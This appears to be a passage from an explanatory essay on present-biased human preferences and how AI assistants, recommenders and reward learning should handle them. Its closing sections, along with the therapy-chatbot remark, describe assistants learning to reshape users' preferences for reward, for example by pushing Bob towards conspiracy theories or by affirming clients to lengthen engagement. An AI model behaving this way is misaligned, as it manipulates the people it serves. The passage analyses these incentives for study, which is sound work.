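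To see how demanding this is, suppose that β is 0.95, δ is 1, and the health benefit arrives all at once after 30 days. Suppose also that this evening is worth 6 if Alice rests and 0 if she exercises, so the difference is still 6. If she makes a single choice today, she exercises when 0.95 times the benefit exceeds 6, so a benefit of 6.4 is enough. Under the never-chosen rule, exercise beats rest only when 0.95³⁰ times the benefit exceeds 6, which requires a benefit of about 28.

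The requirement is so high because the rule considers every series of choices that could lead to either outcome. In some of them, Alice can trade the health benefit for a smaller, earlier one. She might accept a poor offer tomorrow because she foresees that she would otherwise accept a barely better one the day after, and so on for a month. Knowing this today, she doesn't exercise. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the rule may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for decisions about retirement.

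They consider making it more decisive by ignoring such drawn-out series and counting only choices that settle a whole plan at once. If the session is on Thursday, the choice between exercising and skipping remains in dispute, because Alice could settle it on Wednesday or on Thursday. But the result changes if exercising also involves paying a penny on Wednesday. Only Wednesday's Alice can choose between that option and skipping, since by Thursday she has either paid the penny or kept it. She would rather pay and exercise, so that option beats skipping.

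For ordinary decisions about saving and spending, where small adjustments of this sort are always possible, Bernheim and Rangel prove that the only best plan is the one the earliest self would choose. If the first period is short, this is close to the long-run standard. But the result is fairly weak support for that standard because it depends on missing evidence. Alice's Thursday preference about how to use a penny on Wednesday is left out because nobody can offer her that choice on Thursday.

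### Weighing the selves against each other

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, became interested in these questions while deciding whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends, but he had watched other people become parents and come to value time with their children more. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), he treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group whose members disagree, and recommends acting on a weighted average of their utilities. The blog post *Choosing for changing selves I* makes the moral case that a person should take her future selves' values into account because her decisions affect them, though perhaps she may give her current values a little extra weight. She may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put her where she is.

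For Alice, let w be the weight on the evaluation from the day before and 1 − w the weight on the one from the day itself. The average value of the session is

w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−2) = 3w − 2,

so she should go if w is above 2/3.

That threshold depends on the scale of each Alice's utilities, which her choices don't determine. Multiplying all the values of a utility function by the same positive number leaves the choices it represents unchanged. For example, dividing the evaluation from the day before by β turns +1 into +2 without changing anything Alice would choose that day. The average is then 4w − 2, and she should go if w is above 1/2. Arguing about the weights therefore first requires a common scale for the two Alices. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem. One method he considers is to score each self's worst option 0 and its best 1. With only two options, this also puts the threshold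 at 1/2, but it assumes that the two Alices care equally strongly.

Giving the present self extra weight causes another difficulty. Suppose whichever Alice is deciding gets a weight of 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. On the original scale, the session is worth 3 × 0.7 − 2 = +0.1 the day before, so the average favours going. On the day, the earlier evaluation has a weight of only 0.3, so the session is worth 3 × 0.3 − 2 = −1.1. The average now favours skipping it, which is the same reversal that Alice's own preferences show. Fixed weights avoid this, but then someone has to justify a particular number.

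One could base the weights on how long each set of values lasts. Pettigrew (2021) notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that changes in what people value can be long-lasting or short-lived. Alice wants to exercise on most days of her life and wants to stay at home for perhaps an hour a week, so weights based on duration would favour exercising, but they would also favour overtime over the school play.

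Averaging seems better suited to lasting changes of value than to an hour of temptation, but it runs into a problem when the choice itself causes the change. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. The novel would meet her present standards, but writing it would raise her standards above what she had written. Whichever she chooses, she will wish she had chosen otherwise. The self with the higher standards exists only if she writes the novel, so her choice determines which selves' values can be averaged.

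### The authority of the present self

An assistant could simply go by what a person wants now. Past wishes often stop giving us reason to act on them. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then lost all interest in music and took up physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place. It would be odd for an assistant to urge her to join the band because she used to want to.

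In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished wishes that are conditional on their own persistence from wishes that are not. If I want to swim this afternoon, I probably want to only if I still feel like it then. If I stop feeling like it, not swimming doesn't frustrate my wish. Parfit also discussed someone who had always wanted to be a poet and then changed his mind. An ambition like that need not be conditional in this way, so it is less clear why it should stop counting. One answer is that the ambition rests on a judgement about what is worth doing, and the person no longer holds that judgement.

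Neither explanation fits Alice very well. She expected to want unhealthy food later and asked her assistant to refuse any requests for it, so her wish to avoid it did not depend on her continuing to hold it. She also hasn't changed her judgement about exercise. If she has present bias, she signs up for next week's session the same evening she skips this one. Unlike Blandine, who has lost her old ambition, Alice returns to her plan within hours.

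The present self can also be a bad judge of the future. In an example from Pettigrew, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and receive a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't at that age. If only his present taste for rides counted, he should pay. A defender of the present self could reply that Erik now wants to enjoy himself at ninety. That is plausible, but it means his tastes at ninety also count.

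The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy gives a more theoretical defence of the present self in a comment on Stuart Armstrong (2017), *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*. Someone who designs a machine to act for her will judge designs by her goals at that moment, and the best machine by those goals is one that pursues them permanently. The reasoning is sound for anyone with a single opportunity to design a machine, but it applies equally to Alice at every moment. The day before a gym visit, she would design an assistant that makes her go. On the day, she would design one that lets her off tonight and sends her from next week onwards, and if she could redesign it every evening, she would never go.

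Armstrong's post examines the effects of fixing a person's goals at a single moment. He imagines an agent that receives long-term and short-term rewards and discounts the short-term ones more steeply. For example, a long-term reward might keep 0.99 of its weight with each step of delay, while a short-term reward keeps 0.9. The agent plans around long-term rewards but abandons the plan whenever a short-term reward, such as food, sex or a drug, is close. Armstrong considers three ways to make such an agent consistent.

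The most obvious option is for the agent to freeze its present goals. But 30 steps later, the frozen goals give short-term rewards only about 6 per cent of the weight they give long-term ones, and the proportion keeps falling, so in practice the agent stops pursuing pleasure. This doesn't happen in the beta-delta model, where Alice's goals, if frozen the day before, still treat later pleasures and later health alike. Whether siding with a person's plans also eliminates her fun therefore depends on which model describes her inconsistency.

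The agent could instead use one discount rate for both kinds of reward. If both keep 0.99 of their weight per step, the total weight on a steady stream of small pleasures rises from 10 to 100, and the agent starts to organise its life around them. Armstrong's third option begins with how the person sees herself. She may want to be rid of her indulgences if she sees them as sins, or to keep about as many as she has now if she sees them as quirks. The designer then looks for a consistent set of goals that reproduces this way of living more efficiently. For Alice, this might mean an assistant that expects her to miss the occasional Thursday. This option is the most humane of the three, but the assistant has to know which of her habits she would miss, and her answer may change between before dinner and after it.

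### Commitment devices

Perhaps Alice could settle the matter herself by asking for a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes a person for abandoning a plan or makes abandoning it impossible. An example is a savings account she cannot withdraw from until Christmas. By asking for one, she seems to be saying which of her selves should win.

Bernheim and Rangel reply that a person has to choose whether to bind herself before the temptation comes. That choice is also made from a distance, so it can't impartially settle whether distance gives the better view. Asking Alice which of her choices she would like to be bound by doesn't help either, since she must also answer at some particular time.

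How many people want commitment devices also depends on how well they know themselves. The day before the session, a sophisticated Alice values going at +1 and skipping at 0, but expects to skip. She would give up anything worth less than 1 to her for a guarantee that she will go. A naive Alice has the same preferences but would give up nothing, because she thinks she will go anyway. An observer who counted only requests for commitment would conclude that only the sophisticated Alice sides with her long-run self.

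People who foresee only part of their present bias can do worse than people who foresee all of it or none of it. Suppose Alice believes that her β is 0.7 when it is really 0.5. She expects the session to be worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4 on the day, so she agrees to a penalty of 0.5 for skipping, payable at once. On the day, the session is worth −2 to her. She skips it, pays the penalty, and ends up 0.5 worse off than if nobody had offered her the device. A penalty above 2 would have worked. If an assistant sets the small penalty she asks for, she could pay it every week and still skip the session.

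Field research can show how often people accept limits on themselves and what they do afterwards. Examples include studies of commitment in saving (Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, 2006), commitments that fail (Anett John, 2020) and phone use (Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, 2022). But acceptance rates can't settle whether a person's long-run preferences should count for more than her preferences in the moment. A high rate wouldn't refute someone who thinks people judge their needs best in the moment, because those who accept a limit are judging from a distance. The long-run standard could also survive a low rate, since people who don't foresee their own lapses see no reason to accept a limit.

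A request for commitment carries more weight when there is separate evidence that something goes wrong at the moment of choice. Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when it encounters cues associated with the drug. If so, choices made around those cues rest on bad forecasts, and the person's earlier commitments are a better guide. The argument depends on that evidence about the brain, and the fact that Alice skips the gym is not by itself evidence of a similar problem.

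Alice's selves agree about sessions that are far enough away. Even on the evening she skips, she wants to go next Thursday and would happily let the assistant hold her to it. So an assistant that asks a week ahead will always have her consent, but that consent does not bind her when Thursday comes unless someone has already decided that it should.

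## Helping a person who gives in to temptation

Suppose the developers of Alice's assistant have adopted the long-run standard, so her exercise session is worth +2 whatever she thinks of it on the day, and skipping it is worth 0. Suppose also that the assistant cannot change what she wants. It still has to work out her preferences from behaviour that often goes against them, and then help her even though she may refuse.

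### Inferring preferences from inconsistent choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from what she does. Most methods assume she usually picks the best option and otherwise errs at random. If a smoker wants to quit but smokes every day, such a method infers that he likes smoking.

Evans and colleagues allow for systematic errors. Their program models many possible people, who differ in what they value, how steeply they discount future rewards, whether they foresee their own changes of mind, and how randomly they act. It calculates how likely each of them would have been to make the observed choices, and gives more weight to those with a higher probability.

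In one test, a person eats out three times, twice at a donut store and once at a vegetarian cafe. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe. On her trip to the cafe, she takes a longer route that avoids the donut store, which makes little sense for someone who simply likes donuts more. A program that leaves out time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat this trip as a random error.

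A probability of 0.59 isn't much to act on, although it rises if the program assumes that people act less randomly. When 50 human judges saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought she preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. In another test, where the person might not have known which places were open, both the program and the judges rated temptation as a less likely explanation than mistaken beliefs or ordinary preferences. Temptation requires something of a coincidence, since the cafe must be good enough for her to set out for it but not enough for her to walk past the donuts.

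Observing more of a person's behaviour won't necessarily show which policy is best for them by the long-run standard, which discounts exponentially because it sets β to 1. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) consider people who don't discount exponentially, in settings that always end after a limited number of steps. They prove that in nearly every such setting, whatever reward function a person has, a different one would produce exactly the same behaviour but have a different best policy under exponential discounting. This holds even if the observer has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person discounts.

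Two versions of Alice can illustrate the problem. Both are naive and have a β of 1/2. One is the Alice from the exercise example. The other finds the sessions easier but benefits less from them, and she enjoys signing up.

| | Alice who wants to exercise | Alice who likes signing up |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of signing up | 0 | 1 |
| Effort of the session | 6 | 3 |
| Later health benefit | 8 | 2 |
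| Signing up, as she judges it the day before | 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1 | 1 |
| Going, as she judges it on the day | −6 + 4 = −2 | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| Going, with β set to 1 | +2 | −1 |

The second Alice never intends to go, since even in advance the session is worth 0.5 × (−3 + 2) = −0.5 to her. But both women sign up every week and skip every session. If the assistant nags them both to go, it helps the first and harms the second. It could tell them apart by offering to make the booking binding, but the theorem implies that some other pair of reward functions would be indistinguishable even with that option added. Asking each Alice whether she means to go would be simpler, but her answer is a different kind of evidence from her choices, and someone has to decide how far to trust it.

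An assistant that doesn't know how Alice discounts is more likely to misread what she wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an assistant that attributed the late nights to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

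Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate a person's biases from their preferences, because any behaviour fits any reward function under some assumption about how the person plans. For instance, someone who pursues a goal perfectly acts just like someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. Shah and colleagues therefore gave one version of their program some tasks in which it knew what the person wanted, and had another version assume that people plan fairly well. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was small compared with the loss from using a neural network that planned imprecisely. They conclude that assistants will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

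### Giving people more of what they choose

Many online platforms measure what people click on and how long they stay, then supply more of the same, without trying to model people's biases. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), examines what happens when a platform does this solely to make its users happy. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or she may have been hoping someone would take them away.

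In their model, a person looks at a series of items, such as videos. Part of her, which they call system 2, thinks ahead, and another part, system 1, acts on impulse. They treat system 2's preferences as her real ones, which amounts to a version of the long-run standard. A visit goes as follows:

1. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v on average. Watching it costs her W, the value of what she could be doing elsewhere, so she gains v − W.
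2. After each item, system 2 is still interested with probability q. Otherwise she has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to her.
3. Once she has had enough, she leaves as soon as she stops to think about it. But with probability p, the item she has just seen appeals to system 1, and she moves on to the next one without thinking. Each of these extra items costs her W.

If she carries on with probability q after each item, the first phase lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. The second lasts for p/(1 − p), because it may end before it starts. Her expected benefit from a visit is therefore

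(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and the expected length of the visit is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

She foresees all this, and visits only if the expected benefit is positive.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content. Raising either p or q makes visits longer, but q adds items that she wants and p adds items that she doesn't. Here are some results with W at 1 and v at 1.5:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
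|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| More moreish | 4/5 | 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish still | 4/5 | 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Too moreish | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can measure the length of a visit but not its benefit to the person. Switching to either the second or the third kind of content lengthens her visits from 5 items to 6, so the two changes look equally good to the platform, but one makes her better off by 0.5 and the other makes her worse off by 1. If the platform keeps raising p, her visits lengthen until they reach 7.5 items and give her no benefit. If p rises further, she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest visits always leaves the person with a benefit of exactly zero.

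Making the content as dull as possible isn't necessarily best for her, because things that appeal to impulse are often more enjoyable on reflection too. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p. Her benefit is then greatest when p is 1/2, where she watches 6 items and gains 3.5, one point more than with no moreishness. Up to that point, longer visits are a sign that she is better off. But a platform that maximises their length would raise p to about 0.86, where she watches nearly 11 items and gains nothing.

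The problem arises in this model even though the platform has no profit motive, so removing that motive from a real platform would not solve it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that reordered a person's feed for her benefit would face the same difficulty if it used only data on her activity. A personal assistant that learned from what Alice opens would face it too.

The model optimistically assumes that its user knows how much time she will waste, so she never makes a visit that she should expect to regret. If Alice is naive and ignores the impulsive phase, then with p at 3/4 she expects a benefit of 2.5 from each visit but gets −0.5. She keeps coming back for visits of 8 items, which is the best result so far by the platform's measure. Augenblick and Rabin's participants foresaw less than a fifth of their present bias. If that is typical, a platform can't rely on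 its users leaving when its content is bad for them.

### Competing with other temptations

People may not follow a better informed platform's recommendations, even if it recommends only what is good for them. One of the three researchers behind *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, as the first DVD of a Netflix subscription and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

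In the model, each item has an enrichment value, which is what a person gets from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. The person chooses the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and her options always include something outside the platform. The aim is to maximise the enrichment of what she chooses, on or off the platform. The following example uses invented numbers and weights the two values equally, so she picks the option with the highest total.

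| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | −5 | 14 | 9 |
| Revising for an exam (off the platform) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If she would otherwise gamble, the platform should recommend the science show. She would ignore the lecture and gamble, and although the cat videos would also keep her from gambling, they are worth less to her than the show. If she would otherwise revise, both the show and the cat videos would draw her away from something better, so the platform should recommend the lecture, knowing that she will turn it down, or recommend nothing.

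An extra recommendation can also do harm. If the platform offers Alice the show and the cat videos together, she picks the cat videos, and her enrichment drops from 5 to 1. Here a tempting option harms her only if she chooses it, whereas in Gul and Pesendorfer's model it could harm her even if she resisted it.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item that leads to the highest expected enrichment, given everything she might do instead. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option she has at the time. In practice, the platform would have to estimate enrichment and temptation by comparing people's ratings with their choices, assuming that people give more weight to enrichment when rating something than when choosing it. It would also need to know how enriching their outside options are on average, perhaps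 from a survey.

In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this strategy produced more enrichment than recommending by clicks, by ratings, by temptation or by enrichment alone, even when the platform had to estimate the values. It also did best in a simulation that used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. But Anwar and colleagues assumed that those ratings measured pure enrichment, reconstructed what users might have clicked on, and had simulated users choose as the model predicts. The results are good evidence that the strategy works if people behave like the model, but the simulations did not test whether people behave that way.

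### Steering a system that wants attention

Besides reacting to what the system offers, the person can try to train it, for example by skipping songs she doesn't want to hear again. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead she must look for this to be worth the effort.

One of his examples is a person who opens a music service at work and wants calm music. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging but distracting. Her reflective side decides whether to start listening to what the service suggests, and her impulsive side then decides how long she listens. The service tries to maximise listening time and learns what kind of user she is from the suggestions she accepts. It suggests the singer first, because people listen to those songs for longer and many other users really want them.

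Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her per step and the singer 8. If she accepts the singer, the service sees no reason to change, and she gets 8 every time. If she refuses once, she gets 0 now, but the service infers what she wants and plays calm music from then on. With a discount factor of γ per step, refusing is better if

10γ/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ),

or in other words if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps she takes into account. She has to look more than 5 steps ahead. In general, if r(b) is the value of what she wants and r(a) is the value of what tempts her, the critical horizon is

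r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)).

The horizon a person needs is longest when the two values are close. If the singer were worth 9.5, she would have to look 20 steps ahead. A person whose horizon is too short loses only 0.5 per step, but the loss continues for as long as she uses the service, while someone with a longer horizon gives up a fixed amount at the start. In Shirali's model, a person in the first group ends up serving the system's objective even though she can commit to a strategy before the system responds.

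His user discounts exponentially. If she were also present-biased, with a β of 1/2, everything after the present step would count for half as much, and by the same reasoning she would need a horizon of 9 steps instead of 5. So the people who most need to retrain their recommendations are the least likely to think it worthwhile.

A "not interested" button can help, even if clicking it is a slight nuisance. Suppose clicking subtracts 1 from the value she gets, and that she listens to the singer for twice as long as she listens to calm music. Without the button, she can only make her wishes clear by refusing the singer outright, and she gives up the whole 8. With the button, her click makes them clear at once, and she can then accept the singer just under half the time. The singer's songs then bring the service no more listening time than calm music would, so it has no reason to keep suggesting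 them. The step on which she sends the signal is now worth about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 to her instead of 0, and the critical horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5, or further if clicking is less of a nuisance.

She doesn't need to look ahead at all if users like her are common enough. The service then has good reason to start with calm music, provided it knows that these users refuse the singer. The model assumes that it does, and that she knows what each kind of music is worth to her. These are two of its stronger assumptions. The model also assumes that her wishes stay the same for the whole session. In practice, she may want the singer in the evening, and a service that has become too sure she doesn't will get that wrong.

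Shirali suggests that the model also applies to chatbots. A therapy chatbot could keep people talking longer by affirming whatever they say, although this may delay their progress. A client can choose what kind of conversation to start, but may have less control over how long it lasts.

### Deferring to a person who makes mistakes

Besides making recommendations, a personal assistant can book the session, order the food or decline to order it, so it has to decide when to let Alice overrule it. In the off-switch example, an action was worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected value was 2 for acting at once and 6 for deferring to someone who always judged correctly.

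Now let her judge wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring beats acting at once only if e is below 0.4. It is worth 5 if she is wrong one time in ten, and 3 if she is wrong three times in ten. An assistant that acts without asking is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Since good and bad actions have equal stakes here, it should defer to anyone who is wrong less often than that.

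The formula treats Alice's mistakes as independent of what the assistant proposes, but mistakes caused by present bias depend on the proposal. If the assistant proposes the exercise session on the day it would take place, she will veto it every time, and she will approve the fast food nearly as reliably. Suppose one proposal in ten is an exercise session and she judges all the others perfectly. Her overall error rate is 0.1, which seems to strongly favor deferring to her. An assistant that relies on this average will therefore defer to her about exercise too, and she will never go.

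With a β of 1/2, Alice agrees to exercise on the day only if the later benefit is more than twice the effort. By the long-run standard, she should go whenever the benefit exceeds the effort. So the assistant can trust her when she says yes, but when she says no, it can infer only that the benefit is less than twice the effort. She accepts a temptation if the pleasure now is worth more than half of the later harm, so her refusals are reliable and her acceptances aren't. An assistant that knew this could defer to her completely whenever she chose the harder option, and question only her other choices.

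The assistant could also ask her the day before, when her answer agrees with the long-run standard. But she may learn something overnight. Suppose one day in ten she turns out to be ill, which raises the effort of exercising from 6 to 20 and makes the session worth −12. The assistant might let her decide on the day, bind her the day before, or arrange for her to lose something worth 3 if she skips.

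| Arrangement | When she is well | When she is ill | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| She decides on the day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She is bound the day before | +2 | −12 | 0.6 |
| She loses 3 if she skips | +2 | −3 | 1.5 |

The penalty works because it is larger than her reluctance on an ordinary day but much smaller than her reluctance when she is ill. When she is well, going is worth −2 to her at the time and the penalty for skipping is 3, so she goes. When she is ill, going is worth −16 to her, so she stays in bed and accepts the penalty. If she were ill one day in five, binding her would be worth −0.8, which is worse than leaving her alone, but the penalty would still be worth 1.

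### Removing options

Someone who knows a person's bias exactly could also influence her by changing her options. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024), in *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?*, give the example of a doctoral student with a β of 1/3 who can earn her degree through any of three series of projects.

| Route | Cost of each project in turn | Total cost | How costly it looks at the start |
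|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 6, 1, 6 | 13 | 8.33 |
| C | 6, 1, 3, 7 | 17 | 9.67 |

She starts on route A, which has the lowest total cost. After the first project, the rest of A seems to cost 2 + 4/3 = 3.33 and the rest of B seems to cost 1 + 6/3 = 3, so she switches to B. After the next project, she must choose between a cost of 6 now and a cost of 3 now followed by 7. The second option seems to cost 3 + 7/3 = 5.33, so she switches to route C and finishes with a total cost of 17.

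Her supervisor wants her to do the last project on route B. He should cancel only the third project on route C. She will then start out planning to take route A, switch to B as before, and complete it. Route A has to stay on the list even though she won't take it. If B were the only route, she would give up before starting, because its effort would look like 8.33 to her, while the degree, which is worth 24, looks like only 8 from a distance.

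The supervisor's plan costs her 13. If he were thinking only of her, he could cancel the project that costs 1, leaving route A as her only option, and she would finish at a cost of 12. The method works equally well for either purpose, so whether she benefits depends on the helper's goal, which she may not be able to tell from the list of projects.

Finding the right change can also be hard. If one or two removals are enough, the helper can try every possibility, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each further removal. Belova and colleagues prove that no general method is likely to avoid this growth, even when the helper cares about only one task. The problem is easier if no route has many steps.

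### A simulated assistant that she can overrule

Real assistants would have to learn about a person's bias while trying to help her, and would usually let her refuse. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) simulate such an assistant in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*. "Centaur" is their term for a person and a machine that act as one.

The setting is a variant of the street grid that Evans and colleagues used. A person who wants to eat healthily asks a self-driving car to take her to a vegan restaurant, and the direct route passes a doughnut shop. At each step the car proposes a move, and she either allows it or takes over, which takes some effort. She takes over if, at that moment, she values her own plan more than the car's proposal by a margin greater than the effort of taking over. Because she discounts hyperbolically, her plan changes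 near the doughnut shop. The car is judged by her total undiscounted reward, which is the long-run standard.

The car knows where she would most like to eat, but it knows neither how steeply she discounts nor how much she dislikes taking over. It starts with a range of possibilities for both and narrows them down each time she allows or overrules a move. What it can achieve with a steep discounter depends on the cost of overruling it:

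| Cost of taking over | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.2 | She takes over whenever she disagrees, and they end up at the doughnut shop |
| From 0.21 to about 0.4 | She would take over on the direct route, but she accepts a detour that avoids the shop |
| Above about 0.4 | She lets the car drive straight past the shop |

In the middle case, the car tries the direct route on the first few trips, and she takes over when the doughnuts are close. The car infers that she discounts steeply, so on later trips it proposes a detour well before the shop. The detour takes two extra steps, and saving them isn't worth the effort of taking over, so she reaches the vegan restaurant without being overruled.

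The result depends on a few features of the simulation. The car could learn her bias from so few trips partly because it already knew what she wanted, which Skalse and Abate show is hard to infer from behaviour. The simulated person also discounts very steeply, with a reward one step away keeping only about 12 per cent of its value in the trips that Çelikok and colleagues report in detail. She also assumes that the car will do as she wishes after the present move. A person who worked out what the detour was for might be grateful, or she might take over earlier.

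Being able to overrule the assistant is useful when the assistant is wrong. In another of their simulations, the person and the machine disagree about how risky certain moves are. When the machine is right, it gets her to accept some of the moves she had been too cautious to make. When she is right, the machine learns from her interventions to act much as she would, and the pair do far better than if it kept trying its own plan. In both cases the machine adapts to what she will accept. Making it hard to overrule would have protected its mistakes as well as its good advice.

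Sometimes the assistant would have to change the person's mind about the facts first. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that collects rock samples and can test them from a distance. Its sensor is accurate, but the person thinks it is poor and won't let the rover collect a rock without testing it up close. The assistant could repeat the distant test until she is convinced, but if that would take longer than driving to every rock, it does better to follow her less efficient plan.

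## When an assistant gains by changing what a person wants

The simulated car that made a detour around the doughnut shop could not change its passenger's tastes. If it could have put her off doughnuts, it wouldn't have needed the detour. If it could have stopped her caring about her health, it could have taken her to the shop and left her just as content. If the car had been rewarded for her contentment, either change could have earned more reward than the detour. Based on reward alone, it would have had no reason to prefer putting her off doughnuts to making her stop caring about her health.

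### Russell's argument

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks can do better by changing people's preferences to make them more predictable than by just showing people what they already like to click on. Freitas-Groff quotes the passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) and calls the claim bold and surprising.

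Suppose a feed offers Alice one video a day. She wants a cooking video on half of all days and a politics video on the other half, but the feed can't predict which, so she clicks half the time. If she comes to want politics every day, she clicks every time. The feed's score doubles even though she doesn't want any more videos than before.

The same argument applies to any assistant whose reward depends on satisfying people:

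1. Training rewards the assistant for satisfying whatever preferences a person has at the time.
2. She could have preferences that are easier to satisfy than her present ones.
3. Some of the assistant's actions would give her those preferences.
4. The extra reward from the new preferences is greater than the reward the assistant gives up while bringing them about.
5. Training finds the behaviour that earns the most reward, or something close to it.
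6. So the trained assistant will tend to make her preferences easier to satisfy.

Premise 1 describes a design choice, which developers can check. Premises 2 to 5 are empirical and might hold for one system but not another.

There is reasonable evidence that what people are shown or told can change their preferences. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, say that evidence suggests the content people see directly shapes their preferences. Franklin (2022) cites an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, who secretly changed participants' recorded answers about their own views. Many participants then altered their views to match the false record. The argument depends on a feed being able to push people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and neither finding shows this. It is also uncertain whether training produces such strategies.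 Carroll and colleagues consider it an open question whether real recommender systems discover harmful ways of influencing people over long periods.

An assistant can learn to change people's preferences without intending to, if behaviour that happened to change them earned more reward in training. The change isn't necessarily bad. An assistant that taught Alice to enjoy cheap, healthy food would make her easier to satisfy, and she might be grateful.

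### A model with changing preferences

The dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP) formalizes these premises. It has the world states, actions and transition function of an ordinary MDP, plus a set of preference states, Θ. A preference state θ is everything in a person's mind that affects how she evaluates outcomes, including her beliefs and moods.

In the assistance game, chance fixed θ before play began. In a DR-MDP, θ can change at every step. The transition function,

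T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next preference state together, given the present ones and the assistant's action a. Each preference state comes with its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ), which is how a person in that state scores a step.

Each of these functions can score every step, including steps when Alice is in a different preference state. So when Alice asks for healthy food, her function in that state can give a low score to a future in which she happily eats burgers.

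Deciding what belongs in θ is difficult. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning method would produce if applied to her now, so the distinctions in the model depend on that method. Such methods don't separate convictions from cravings. If Alice turns down breakfast because she has just eaten, a crude method might record a change in her preferences, though it would be odd to describe it that way.

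### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an assistant can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his original self at the next step. His two selves score the assistant's actions as follows:

| Bob's preference state | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
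|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Over three steps, the original Bob scores constant conspiracy theories at −300 and inaction at +30. The conspiracy theorist he could become scores them at +300 and −300, respectively. This is a case of normative ambiguity, meaning that no single policy is best under every preference state the person could reach.

In the model, the assistant's influence on Bob is measured against an inaction policy, under which the assistant does nothing at every step. A policy influences Bob if it makes any sequence of preference states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on more or less likely than it would be under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best for that objective influences him. If even one of the best policies does not, there is no influence incentive, although the assistant might still influence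 him.

This definition includes side effects. Suppose developers reward an assistant only for behaving as randomly as possible. If its random behaviour changes what people want, the objective creates an influence incentive even though the reward has nothing to do with people. Earlier definitions mostly left such cases out, but Carroll and colleagues include them because the person's preferences change either way.

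The definition also depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is clearer for Bob than for someone using social media. Studies of how recommendation algorithms affect people have compared the algorithms with chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all. An algorithm might count as influencing someone relative to one of these baselines but not another.

Bob's numbers also fit a second story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she rates nudging −100 and being left alone +10. After exercising, she is energised and rates nudging +100 and being left alone −100. She then wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't want it to.

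Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but a rule based only on the rewards and transitions can't recommend both, because these are identical in the two cases. Diana might be right that she should be left alone, but anyone who wants to treat the two differently must draw on something outside the model, such as how exercise and conspiracy theories tend to affect people's judgement.

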